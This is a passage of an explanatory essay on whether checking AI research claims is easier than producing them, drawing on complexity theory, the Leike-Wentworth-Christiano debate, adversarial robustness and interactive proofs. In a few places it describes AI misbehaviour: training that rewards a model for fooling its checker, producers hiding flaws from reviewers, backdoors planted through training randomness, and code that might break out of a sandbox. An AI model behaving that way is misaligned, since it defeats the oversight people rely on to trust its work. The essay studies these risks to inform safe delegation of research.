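# Whether checking AI research claims is easier than producing them

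## The question and the ideas needed to ask it

Checking a research claim means telling whether it is true, while producing one means arriving at a claim that is true and worth having. Many plans for letting AI systems do AI research rely on the assumption that checking is easier than producing, so that people could hand over the work and still judge the results. The assumption comes from computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work it takes to solve problems. Some problems have solutions that seem very hard to find but are very easy to check. Whether research claims are like that varies a good deal with the kind of claim.

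The gap between finding an answer and checking it is widest in factoring. Starting in 1991, RSA Laboratories published a series of challenge numbers, each the product of two large primes, and invited the public to find the primes. A common form of encryption, also named RSA, is secure because this is hard to do. One of the numbers, RSA-896, has 896 binary digits, or 270 decimal digits. In *RSA-896*, the security researcher Stephen Weis (2026) reported that he had factored it on September 19, 2026 with Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. According to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors (GPUs), and the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, equivalent to one GPU running for 30 years. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, counted it as the second factoring record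 in 16 days.

Weis printed the two factors, each 135 digits long, and anyone can check them by multiplying. The method taught in school needs 135 × 135, or 18,225, single-digit multiplications plus additions, which a computer finishes in well under a thousandth of a second. A reader can check the last three digits by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489, the product of those endings is 449,391, and RSA-896 ends in 391. Passing this test doesn't confirm that the factors are right, because many wrong pairs have the same endings, but failing it would show that they are wrong.

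### Witnesses, P and NP

Complexity theorists call the pair of factors a witness: a piece of evidence that lets a checker confirm an answer quickly. "Quickly" has a technical meaning here. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of the length of the input, such as n² or n³ for an input of length n. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have witnesses that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Put exactly, a problem is in NP if there is a fast checking program V, which takes an input x and a proposed witness w, such that:

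- when the true answer for x is "yes", at least one w of polynomial length makes V accept;
- when the true answer is "no", V rejects every w.

No w can make V accept a false "yes", so the checker doesn't need to trust whoever supplied w. Factoring fits the definition when rephrased as a yes-or-no question, such as "does this number have a factor between 1 and k?", with the factor as the witness. Every problem in P is also in NP, because the checking program can ignore the witness and solve the problem itself. The definition does not require a witness for "no" answers, and for many problems in NP nobody knows of one.

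In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 users of a social network who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed list means looking up 44,850 pairs. To find such a list, Fortnow writes, nobody knows a significantly faster method than trying every possible group of 300, and in a network of three billion people the number of those groups has more than two thousand digits. The general problem, in which the group size is part of the question, is NP-complete, which means that a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Tens of thousands of other problems are equivalent to it in this sense, including colouring a map with three colours so that no neighbouring countries match.

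The P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same, meaning that every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Basu and Sabin (2026) note in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* that most computer scientists believe the classes differ. Nobody has proved this, or that factoring is hard. One known factoring method took thirty GPU-years, but a much faster one might exist even if P and NP differ.

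The question was connected to research from the start. In 1956 the logician Kurt Gödel wrote to John von Neumann that if a machine could find a proof of length n in about n or n² steps, mathematicians could leave their work on yes-or-no questions to machines. 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese news article, recounts the letter and the 1971 paper on theorem proving in which Stephen Cook set out the modern problem. A proof written out in full formal detail is a witness for the theorem it proves. So if P equalled NP, one could efficiently find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof was not too long, as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026).

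### Where P versus NP stands

The question was still open on December 5, 2026, according to Eisele. The nearest result came on November 23, when the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that Leslie Valiant conjectured in the late 1970s.

Valiant's conjecture concerns two similar functions of a matrix. For a two-by-two matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger matrices, both functions add up products, one for each way of picking one entry from each row and column and multiplying the picked entries. The only difference is that the determinant gives half of the products a minus sign. The minus signs allow shortcuts, so a computer can easily find the determinant of a large matrix, while the best known methods for the permanent take about 2ⁿ steps on an n-by-n matrix.

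VP is, roughly, the class of polynomials that a computer can work out with a polynomial number of additions and multiplications. VNP contains the polynomials obtained by summing a polynomial in VP over every string of 0s and 1s of a certain length. Those strings correspond to the witnesses in NP. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic proved that the permanent needs at least 2 to the power c(log n)^(4/3) operations, for some constant c, and that OpenAI proved a slightly weaker bound with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Either bound is enough to show that the permanent is outside VP, because any fixed power nᵏ equals 2 to the power k log n, and both exponents eventually outgrow k log n.

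This does not settle P versus NP, because algebraic circuits, which can only add and multiply, may be much weaker than ordinary computers. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow gives a case where the analogy fails. It is NP-complete to decide whether any input makes a simple circuit of AND and OR gates output "true", but it is easy to test whether an algebraic circuit of the VP kind computes anything other than zero, by plugging in random numbers and checking whether the result is zero.

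Specialists disagree about how soon a proof of P ≠ NP will come. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, raised his confidence in P ≠ NP to 96 percent after the two proofs. He had lowered it from 97 to 95 when the same companies refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture about how slow such problems must be. A day later Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that he now felt a proof of P ≠ NP was not far away. Fortnow, on December 3, still expected no proof in his lifetime "by man or machine".

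Basu and Sabin, writing for the news site Axios, reported speculation that AI companies were holding back mathematics too dangerous to publish. Aaronson was "virtually certain" that the companies had unpublished results in cryptography, but much less confident about what they were. *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that a paper people had expected to break RSA came out on November 30 and did not break it. Even breaking RSA would not settle P versus NP, because factoring could be easy while NP-complete problems are hard.

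A proof settling whether P equals NP might change less than expected for someone planning a research programme. Fortnow warned in Computational Complexity that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow for anyone to use, and that P could differ from NP while existing software works well on the problems people care about. His own example shows that a polynomial-time algorithm can be impractical. Trying every group of 300 in a network of n people takes roughly n³⁰⁰ steps, which counts as polynomial time but would never finish. The theory describes how the computation required grows in the worst case, so the effort needed to check a particular finding about a particular AI model has to be determined from evidence.

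### What the comparison is between

The comparison that matters for delegating research is between arriving at a true claim and telling whether a given claim is true. Merely stating a claim takes little effort. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) gives the example "Eat only bison and broccoli", a diet that takes seconds to state but would take years to test for benefits. Wei rightly counts this as a task where checking is harder than proposing, but someone who wanted a diet that worked would also have to run the trials, probably on many diets.

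Suppose a guess takes time g, a reliable check takes time c, and a fraction p of guesses is true. A producer who guesses and checks until a guess passes will spend (g + c)/p on average. If a guess takes a minute, a check takes an hour and one guess in a hundred is true, producing a true claim takes about 102 hours, and checking it afterwards takes one hour. On these assumptions, producing a true claim always takes at least as long as checking it, because the producer has to run at least one check.

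The assumptions can fail. Whoever made RSA-896 chose two primes and multiplied them, and so knew with almost no work that both begin with the digit 6. Someone given that claim without the factors would have had to factor the number to be sure of it, which would have taken 30 GPU-years. A producer who does not care whether a claim is true also avoids the work of finding out, and does only the work g.

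Producing or checking a claim uses several kinds of resources, including time, computing, samples and skill. The RSA-896 job took ten days and 30 GPU-years of computing. Samples are observations, such as people in a diet trial or recorded runs of an AI model. Skill is the expertise a job demands, and it is often the scarcest of these resources. A check that takes only an hour is still hard to get if just twenty people in the world understand the subject. A claim can be easier to check than to produce in terms of one resource and no easier in terms of another. Wei notes that following someone else's data-processing code closely enough to know that it works can take as long as writing it.

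How hard it is to check a claim also depends on what the claim is. Wei says that any layperson can quickly verify that a website like Instagram works, though building it took engineers years. This is true if "works" means that the pages load and the photographs appear, but a layperson cannot tell by looking that the site never leaks a password.

The difficulty of checking also depends on what the checker receives and from whom. In the easiest case, the producer supplies evidence, as Weis did, and the checker only has to go through it. How much work this saves depends on the evidence. A pair of factors settles the matter, but a chart from an experiment may leave most of the checking to do. Without evidence, the checker has only the claim and may have to repeat the research, like the stranger asked to believe that both factors begin with 6.

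Experimental claims are much harder to check when the producer gains from fooling the checker. This incentive makes no difference when checking the factors of a number, because the checker can simply multiply them. But suppose a researcher tests a useless training trick twenty times, using a standard that such a trick passes by chance one time in twenty. The probability of at least one false success is about 64 percent. If the researcher reports only one successful run, every number in the report is genuine, and the checker cannot tell it from an honest report of a single run.

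AI research makes very different kinds of claims. Capabilities research aims to make AI systems able to do more, or to do it at lower cost. A typical claim is that a change to the training method reaches the same test score with half the computation. A checker can train one model each way and compare them, which may be expensive but is a definite procedure. Alignment research aims to make AI systems act as their developers intend, and to show that they do. A typical claim is that a model will not deceive its users after release. No single run can settle that, and nobody can list in advance all the situations the claim covers. This difference does not strictly separate the two fields, since a single transcript can settle an alignment claim such as "this model lied to this user".

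### Why the answer matters

The checking advantage, meaning how much less expert time it takes to check research than to produce it, sets a limit on how much research people can safely delegate. If checking a finding takes a tenth of the expert time that producing it would, a team can vouch for ten times as much research as it could do alone. If checking takes as much time as producing, delegating research to an AI system saves the team no time unless the team accepts some results unchecked. Jan Leike, who has led alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, has argued that evaluation is generally easier than generation, and plans for automating alignment research rely on that argument.

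An easy check can also serve as a training signal. In reinforcement learning, a developer lets a model attempt a task many times, scores each attempt, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Anything that can check an answer can also score it. Wei drew from this what he called verifier's law, which holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is "proportional" to how easily its solutions can be checked. He named five conditions: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the score closely tracks real quality, and the scores rank solutions by quality instead of only passing or failing them. When these conditions hold, a model can take a great many learning steps and get a lot of information from each.

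Wei's main public example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly proposes and scores solutions to problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of side one. He also points out that people can make a task easier to check by preparing in advance. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a good set of test cases lets a reviewer check a program without reading it line by line. Someone still has to write the key or the tests, but they can be reused on every attempt.

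Wei's evidence does not establish that the relationship is "proportional". His chief evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. He also observes that a benchmark that is hard to verify is unlikely to become popular, so there are few of the cases that would test the law. The machine-checked proofs of 2026 fit the law well, but mathematics is where we would expect it to fit best.

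If Wei is roughly right, AI systems will improve fastest at research whose results are easy to check, and people will get the least help with claims that are hard to check, where they need it most. Wei also requires that the score track real quality, and the checker is at risk when it doesn't. Training rewards whatever passes the check, so if the check is imperfect, some wrong answers will pass and further training will make them more common. A developer can therefore unintentionally produce a model that is rewarded for fooling the checker.

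## The dispute over whether checking is easier in general

While working at OpenAI, Jan Leike argued in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that judging alignment research probably takes less work than doing it, because evaluation is easier than generation in many other areas. OpenAI hoped to build an AI system that could do alignment research, and Leike thought people could then spend their time judging its work instead of doing the research themselves. He wrote that they should discard anything they could not rigorously evaluate.

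### Leike's examples and exceptions

He began with formal problems, where the widespread belief that P ≠ NP supports him. He added that for most of these problems, such as searching for proofs, finding a solution with known algorithms takes longer than checking one.

The rest of his examples are informal. A game worth watching has to be easy enough for most of the audience to tell who is ahead, but hard enough to play that the best players stand out. Shoppers can compare smartphones without being able to build one. Companies have to judge employees' work in much less time than the work takes, and Leike argued that their promotions and firings would be essentially random if they could not. Academic reviewers spend hours on papers that took months to produce, and still agree with one another more often than chance would predict.

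Leike's explanations for games and jobs also make those examples weaker evidence about other activities. If games that nobody can follow find no audience, and companies that cannot judge their staff lose to competitors, then the games and jobs that survive are mostly ones that people can judge. Alignment research was not selected this way. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who largely shares Leike's view of checking, notes in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that researchers in other areas often pick problems because they look tractable, whereas people took up alignment because it was important.

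Leike himself pointed out a limit to the example of consumer products. Buyers of nutritional supplements would need expensive laboratory equipment to find out what the supplements contain, and many contain less of the active ingredient than the label claims. People can judge a phone because they notice most of what they care about by using it.

Leike granted several exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a given scribble is yours. Encrypting a picture of a dog is easy, but telling whether a block of scrambled data is an encrypted picture of a dog is very hard. Adversarial inputs, designed to fool the evaluator, may also be much harder to judge than ordinary ones. For instance, Go programs that play far better than any human have weaknesses that simple tricks exploit.

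Leike left open how much easier evaluation is when the evaluator cannot try things out. If an AI system has written code that might break out of its sandbox, the closed-off environment where developers run untrusted programs, reviewers can't run the code until they have read it carefully. He thought rewriting it from scratch might be easier than finding a flaw someone had hidden in it.

Leike's last argument was that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to do, people would be in trouble even without AI. Someone who solved the problem could not convince anyone else, because nobody could tell whether the solution was any good, so every developer would have to find a solution alone. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) added that the world would then have to wait for everyone to have the same ideas.

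This argument is weaker than it looks, because people who read a colleague's proposal usually also have reason to think the colleague is honest and wants the plan to work. Leike's plan assumes that nobody can rely on this with an AI system. He also did not discuss here that poor judgement could lead people to adopt a bad solution, rather than reject a good one, without knowing that anything had gone wrong. He did write that the evidence did not imply that alignment research is easier to evaluate, but was "gesturing very heavily" in that direction.

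### The halting example

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, disputed the general principle in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He pointed out that NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Examples from NP therefore support only the claim that checking is easier than finding for problems in that class. They are not evidence about whether a new problem belongs to it.

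He then gave a case where checking is harder. A program halts if it eventually stops instead of running forever. Writing a program that halts is easy, since it can just print "hello" and stop. But Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it halts.

Suppose a program H could always determine whether a given program halts on a given input. Someone could then write a second program, D, that takes the text of a program and uses H to check whether that program halts when given its own text as input. D loops forever if H outputs "halts" and stops if H outputs "runs forever". When D is run on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H outputs about it. H is wrong either way, so no such H exists.

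Several commenters objected that Wentworth had compared two different tasks. The producer writes one program of their choice, while the checker has to handle any program that anyone could write. Anybody who receives the "hello" program can see that it halts, because it contains no loops. One commenter said that "generate" in Wentworth's example means finding a problem that has a given solution, which is usually easy, whereas in discussions of P and NP it means finding a solution to a given problem, which can be hard.

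This objection is mathematically correct, but whether it helps someone who delegates research depends on who chooses the work the checker receives. If an AI system chooses, the checker may well have to be prepared for any work it could submit.

### Sending work back

Christiano replied in the comments with the example of a request for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Anyone can meet the request by making a twelve-inch pile. Judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches would require very precise instruments and some agreement about what "tall" means, but a customer who receives such a pile can ask for a taller one. Likewise, someone who asks for a program that halts might receive one that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic and stops if it finds one. Whether it ever stops is a deep question about the foundations of mathematics, but the customer can say "try again"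 without answering it.

Wentworth answered that this works for borderline cases but not against an adversary. An adversary would look for work that seems clearly right to the customer but is wrong, so the customer would have no reason to send it back. He also disputed Christiano's everyday examples, such as the claim that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one. Wentworth argued that reviewing is easier only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing one carried a death sentence.

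Christiano replied that if making an error carried a death sentence, nobody would be competent to write papers either. He was right to hold both tasks to the same standard. A quick review and a careful proof are meant to give different levels of confidence, so we learn little about whether checking is easier than producing by comparing the effort they take. For delegation, he thought a "meaningful probability" of catching a serious fault was enough.

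Christiano conceded that it is much harder to verify that arbitrary software is secure than to write secure software, because an attacker can concentrate on hiding one flaw while a defender has to look everywhere. But he thought the defender still has an advantage in checking, because even if a flaw is hard to find, it is usually easy to confirm once someone has found and explained it. AI systems could look for flaws, and people could confirm them. He challenged Wentworth to produce software with a vulnerability that people struggle to confirm even after someone has pointed it out.

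Leike's 2023 talk builds on this idea by sorting tasks into levels. Level one contains tasks that people can reliably evaluate by themselves. Level two contains tasks that they can evaluate with an AI assistant whose own job is a level-one task. Writing a large program is a level-two task if an assistant can point to possible bugs and a person can confirm each one. Level-two alignment research would have no flaws that people could confirm if someone pointed them out. Leike said the hard part is knowing which level a task is on, and therefore whether to trust the assistant with it.

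Another commenter on Wentworth's post objected that finding flaws does not lead to trust, because confirming a flaw is much easier than confirming that there are none. An AI system reports a problem, people fix it, and the system reports another. When the system eventually reports nothing, people still have to decide whether that means the work is sound.

Wentworth replied that if flaws that people could not confirm were common, he would "usually expect to not notice them", so the lack of examples is weak evidence that they are rare. He suggested that juries, which are notoriously unreliable, show that an ordinary person often cannot tell when one lawyer has pointed out a real flaw in the other's case. A commenter replied that juries might be unreliable for other reasons, such as misunderstanding or ignoring their instructions.

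A search that finds no flaws is weaker evidence that a design is sound when people can't confirm every kind of flaw. Suppose a design has an even chance of having a serious flaw, and a perfect search finds every flaw people can confirm. If they can confirm any flaw, a search that finds nothing shows that the design is sound. If they can confirm only half of the flaws that might occur, a search that finds nothing still leaves a one-in-three chance that the design has one, and further searching can't lower that chance.

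Before leaving the discussion, Christiano suggested that people could investigate this by looking for flaws that take an hour to confirm, then ten hours, then a hundred, and seeing how common each kind is. They could also study areas where the truth eventually comes out. For example, if Alice says a program is vulnerable and nobody can follow her reasoning, she can prove it by breaking into the program. Christiano had looked at entries to a contest for C programs that hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone explained them.

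The contest is decent evidence about short programs but weaker evidence about alignment, where Alice might have no way to demonstrate that she is right. For example, if the claim is that a model would betray its users after release, nobody wants to check it by releasing the model and waiting.

Wentworth and Christiano continued to disagree. Christiano had written in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that in research and development, checking is much easier than producing "in virtually every domain". In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth gave approximately zero probability to Christiano being right about this. Leike had used the example of shoppers choosing good phones, but Wentworth considered his own keyboard, water bottle, desk and refrigerator. He thought that researching any one of them in depth would usually reveal a fault he hadn't noticed and would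 gladly have paid to fix. Buyers do not notice such faults, so manufacturers have no reason to fix them. He expected alignment work delegated to AI to have hidden faults for the same reason, although he still saw some chance that delegating most of it would succeed.

One commenter replied that the comparison should be with what the buyer could have made. Wentworth's refrigerator may have faults he cannot see, but he would have built a far worse one himself. That seems right, so his household goods are not examples of checking being harder than producing. They do show that people can choose better things than they could make and still miss faults that matter to them. Missing a fault in a refrigerator means a higher electricity bill, but the faults people miss in an AI system they are about to give a great deal of power might be the only ones that matter.

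### Choosing what counts as a proof

One commenter replied to Wentworth with a small theorem. The commenter first distinguished a decision problem from a proof system for it. A decision problem is a set of yes-or-no questions, such as "does this map have a three-colouring?" A proof system is a rule for what counts as a proof of a "yes", together with a program that checks proofs. The system must be sound, meaning that no false "yes" has a proof, and complete, meaning that every true "yes" has one.

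If people must use a bad proof system chosen in advance, checking proofs can take more work than producing them. But suppose they can use any proof system they like, and an algorithm A solves the problem. Given a question x, A finds a proof if there is one and otherwise reports that there is none. People can then define a new system in which every proof is blank. To check the blank proof for x, the checker runs A on x and accepts if A finds a proof in the old system. This new system is sound and complete, and checking in it takes exactly as much work as solving. So for a fixed problem, checking never has to be harder than solving if people can choose the proof system. As the commenter said, this is the familiar fact that every problem in P is also in NP.

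A similar theorem holds for software tools. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, in *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, compare two kinds of tool. An analyser reads a program and produces a true statement about it, such as "x always ends up between 1 and 5". A verifier reads a program and a statement about it, and answers "true" or "don't know". Anyone with an analyser can turn it into a verifier of equal power by running it and testing whether its statement implies the one being checked. For example, "x always ends up between 1 and 5" implies "x always ends up less than 10".

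A verifier cannot always be turned into an analyser. If there are finitely many statements to consider, one can build an analyser by running the verifier on all of them. Cousot and colleagues proved that for an infinite set of statements, no general method turns reasonable verifiers into equally powerful analysers. They also proved a version of Rice's theorem, which says that, apart from trivial cases, no tool of either kind can be both always right and able to establish every true statement about what programs do. Leike had cited Rice's theorem as a reason to worry about checking code, but the theorem limits anyone trying to work out the truth about arbitrary programs as much as it limits the checker.

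These theorems don't refute Wentworth, because they apply when the producer and the checker face the same question, and in his example the producer chooses the question. The blank-proof construction also needs an algorithm A that solves the problem, and no algorithm solves the halting problem for all programs.

The freedom to choose a method of checking matters in practice. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) describes grading AI models by having another model compare each answer with a reference answer. This works well when a question has a single correct answer. When the answer is a graph (a network of points and lines), the grader may have to work out whether two graphs that look different are the same graph with its points rearranged. It can be much simpler to ignore the reference and check directly that the graph has the properties the question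 asked for.

A producer who writes out every step also gives the checker much more to work with than a bare answer. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested this on difficult mathematics. Three AI models wrote solutions, human annotators marked each step as right or wrong, and each model then judged the steps of its own solutions. All three judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. A checker that approved every step would score exactly the share of steps that were correct, so the result shows only that the models did better than approving everything. This is some evidence for Leike's principle, but it does not show that the models could reliably find errors.

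### Existential and universal claims

Much of the disagreement goes away once we look at the claim's logical form. One commenter suggested splitting the argument into two statements. The first is that doing something for all inputs is harder than doing it for one, and the second is that finding a noteworthy example is harder than confirming that it is noteworthy. The commenter thought both were probably true. Wentworth had been defending the first, and Christiano the second.

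An existential claim is a claim that at least one thing of some kind exists, such as "This program has a security hole." A single example proves it. Problems in NP have this form, with the witness as the example. For the security hole, the witness is a working attack. A universal claim is a claim that something is true in every case, such as "This program has no security holes." One counterexample refutes it, but no single example proves it. The corresponding class, coNP, contains the yes-or-no problems whose "no" answers have witnesses that an algorithm can check quickly.

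Most theorists believe that NP and coNP are different. If so, there are universal problems for which no proof system gives every true "yes" a short proof, though some true cases may still have one. For example, a program without loops obviously halts on every input, even though no method can decide this for all programs. Christiano's customer, who sends back whatever is unclear, is in effect asking for work that is easy to check. Another commenter pointed out that websites do something similar. It is hard to verify that a piece of HTML, the language of web pages, is harmless, so most sites make their users write in a simpler notation that leaves little room for harmful code. This strategy fails if none of the good solutions are easy to check, and we cannot learn from complexity theory whether that is true of alignment.

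A third form of claim, that some method works in every case, combines the other two. Such claims belong to a class called Σ₂, one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy. Theorists conjecture that these problems would remain hard even for someone who could get the answer to any NP question instantly.

Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, give an example of all three from machine learning. They studied classifiers, networks that sort inputs such as images into categories. An adversarial example is an ordinary image altered too slightly for a person to care, but enough to change the network's answer. Here f(x) is the network's answer on image x, and ε is the largest change that counts as small.

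- The claim that an adversarial example exists is existential: for some x′ within ε of x, f(x′) ≠ f(x). The altered image is the witness, and a checker only has to measure the change and run the network twice. Deciding whether there is such an image is NP-complete.
- The claim that the network is robust at x is universal: for every x′ within ε of x, f(x′) = f(x). Deciding this is coNP-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems in coNP.
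- The claim that the network can be made robust has the third form: for some permitted setting of its internal numbers, every x′ within ε of x gets the same answer as x. Deciding this is complete for Σ₂.

These results hold for a common type of network, built from additions, multiplications by constants and a step that replaces negative numbers with zero. Marro and Lombardi think the difference in level helps explain why researchers keep breaking new defences. An attacker can break a defence by finding a single bad image, so the designer has to build a network that has none.

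The same three forms occur in claims about language models. "Some prompt makes this model reveal its password" is existential, and producing such a prompt proves it. "No prompt does" is universal. "There is a way to train the model so that no prompt makes it reveal its password" has the third form, and much alignment research is an attempt to establish claims like it.

On this view, checking can be easier than producing and still be too hard. *A Note on the Hardness of Verifying and Generating Reductions* (2026) proves this for reductions, which translate every question of one kind into a question of another kind with the same answer. When both kinds of question are easy to answer, checking that a translation works on every input of a certain length is coNP-complete. Deciding whether any working translation of limited size exists is Σ₂-complete, which is one level higher in the polynomial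 hierarchy. When the questions are as hard as NP, both tasks move up a level, so the gap remains.

Leike and Christiano therefore have good grounds for saying that checking a method is easier than finding one, and Wentworth has equally good grounds for saying that checking can still be out of reach. A research manager needs checking to be feasible, and it can be much easier than finding a method without being feasible. If finding a safe training method would take a million years and checking one would take a thousand, checking would be far easier but would still take too long to be useful.

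These theorems are about the worst case, and Marro and Lombardi proved theirs with networks they built to encode logical puzzles. Real networks may be easier to check. To test this, they took small image classifiers for which they could calculate exactly how far an image had to change before the classifier's answer changed. They then ran seven standard attacks, which search for adversarial examples but don't guarantee finding the nearest one. The best result from the seven overestimated the true distance by only 2 to 5 percent on average, so searching for counterexamples came close to the truth about a universal claim.

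This is encouraging for Christiano's side, because the researchers could measure how much the search had missed. But the errors were all in the unsafe direction, making the networks look slightly more robust than they were. The networks were small, and everyone agreed on what counted as a flaw. Nobody has an exact calculation to compare a search against when the claim is that a large language model will never deceive its users.

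A weaker claim can also be easier to establish. Marro and Lombardi describe a defence that, instead of training a robust network, attacks each image as it arrives and raises a warning if a small change would alter the network's answer. Running this defence perfectly is NP-hard, but that is one complexity level below training a robust network. The user learns whether they can rely on the answer for that image, which may be all they need.

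### When checking costs more than producing

A producer who has good reason to believe a claim got that reason from something like a proof, an experiment or knowledge of how they built the thing. If they can pass all of it on, the checker can at worst repeat the whole process, which takes as much work as it took the producer. A commenter on Wentworth's post made nearly the same argument about halting. Someone who knows that their program halts either has a proof, which they can hand over, or followed a process they trust, and checking becomes harder only if they don't share the history of that process. So checking can take more work than producing in two cases, either because the producer never did enough to show that their true claim is true, or because their evidence does not reach the checker.

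Programmers are often right about their programs without being able to show it. A careful programmer may write a secure program by sticking to techniques they understand well, and never prove that it is secure. If the customer wants near certainty, somebody has to do work that the programmer skipped. Part of this extra work comes from the higher standard of confidence, and the programmer would have had to do it too to be equally sure.

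The standard example of evidence not reaching the checker is someone handing over a product of two large primes, such as RSA-896, without its factors. No known general method of confirming that the number is such a product is much faster than factoring it.

Abadi, Allender and colleagues (1990), in *On Generating Solved Instances of Computational Problems*, worked out what this kind of reversal requires. They consider a program that quickly produces a puzzle and its solution. They call the program invulnerable if every fast solver that sees only the puzzle fails at least some fixed fraction of the time, for infinitely many puzzle lengths. Such programs are closely related to one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse and are the basic ingredient of modern cryptography.

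This is easy to get wrong. One natural method starts with a secret list of true and false values for some variables. The program then writes random three-variable conditions that the secret values satisfy, such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". With enough conditions, anyone can recover the secret by counting. A variable whose secret value is "true" appears as "true" four times for every three times it appears as "false", because the program never writes a condition whose three parts are all wrong.

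P ≠ NP may not be enough to make such hiding possible. Even if some puzzles are hard to solve, there might be no quick way to produce hard puzzles along with their solutions. Abadi and colleagues showed that a broad family of proof techniques cannot rule this out. Few people doubt that one-way functions exist, since much of computer security relies on them, but this kind of reversal needs a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, the belief behind Leike's first example.

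New kinds of evidence can also remove a reversal. MathWorld, an online mathematics encyclopedia, reports that in 2005 Don Reble constructed a 1,084-digit number and a proof that it is the product of two primes, although it had no known factorisation. Vitto later found a hidden weakness in the construction and factored the number, and in 2021 published a new type of certificate without this weakness. A checker can now be sure that such a number has exactly two prime factors without learning either of them.

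Some evidence cannot be passed on. You know that a signature is yours because you remember writing it, but you cannot give that memory to a bank clerk. A company may know from confidential records that its model behaved well with a million customers, but be unable to show those records to outsiders. The clerk and the outsiders then have to find other evidence or take someone's word for it. An audience member at Leike's talk observed that the reverse is true of digital signatures. Anyone can verify one with a public key, but forging one without the secret key is extremely hard. Cryptographers designed them so that signers can give everyone the evidence they need without revealing the secret key.

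A dishonest producer may withhold evidence deliberately, as in an example from alignment research in Leike's post. Developers use random numbers when they train a model, for instance to set its starting values. Someone who controls those numbers can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular secret input sets off. That person could quickly prove that the backdoor exists by revealing the input. A reviewer without it has to check the claim that no input sets off anything harmful, and the training code may look normal. A reviewer who knew about the trick could insist on supplying the random numbers, but Leike was worried about a reviewer who had never heard of it.

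## What a weak checker can learn by questioning a stronger prover

Random numbers can save a checker most of the work, although they can also hide a backdoor from a reviewer, as in Leike's example. In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to use random numbers to check the product of two matrices quickly.

Suppose someone claims that multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, A and B, gives C. The schoolbook method takes 1,000 multiplications for each of C's million entries, or a billion in all. Freivalds' checker picks a random list r of 1,000 zeros and ones, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares the outcome with C times r. Multiplying a matrix by a list takes a million multiplications, so the three products take about three million.

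If C is right, the two outcomes always match. If C has a single wrong entry, in column 7, the outcomes differ whenever the seventh number in r is 1, which happens half the time. A C with more errors also passes at most half the time. In any row with an error in column 7, once the other numbers in r are fixed, the errors can cancel for at most one of the two possible values of the seventh number. Twenty rounds with fresh lists take 60 million multiplications, and the probability that a wrong C passes all of them is below one in a million.

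The checker must choose r after receiving C, because someone who knew r in advance could put errors in C that cancel out. The checker also has to accept a tiny chance of being wrong, which the definition of NP does not allow.

### Asking questions

Asking questions lets a checker verify more. Suppose the checker is colour-blind and holds two balls that feel identical, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. The checker puts the balls behind their back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they have changed places. The friend can always tell if the colours differ, but can only guess if they are the same, with less than a one-in-a-million chance of being right twenty times in a row. The checker must keep each coin toss secret from the friend, as with Freivalds' list.

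The same trick can confirm a universal claim, for example that no rearrangement of the points in one 50-point graph turns it into a second one. The number of possible rearrangements has 65 digits. The checker secretly picks one of the two graphs, shuffles its points and asks the prover which graph it was. The prover can answer reliably only if the claim is true, so twenty right answers are again enough.

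Both examples are interactive proofs, in which a weak checker questions a stronger prover that it doesn't trust. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, give the standard definition, which has two requirements:

- Completeness: if the claim is true, an honest prover gets the checker to accept with probability at least 1 − a.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, the checker rejects with probability at least 1 − b, whatever the prover does.

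Here a and b are error rates that add up to less than 1. For one round with the balls, a is 0 and b is 1/2, and the checker can make b as small as it likes by running more rounds.

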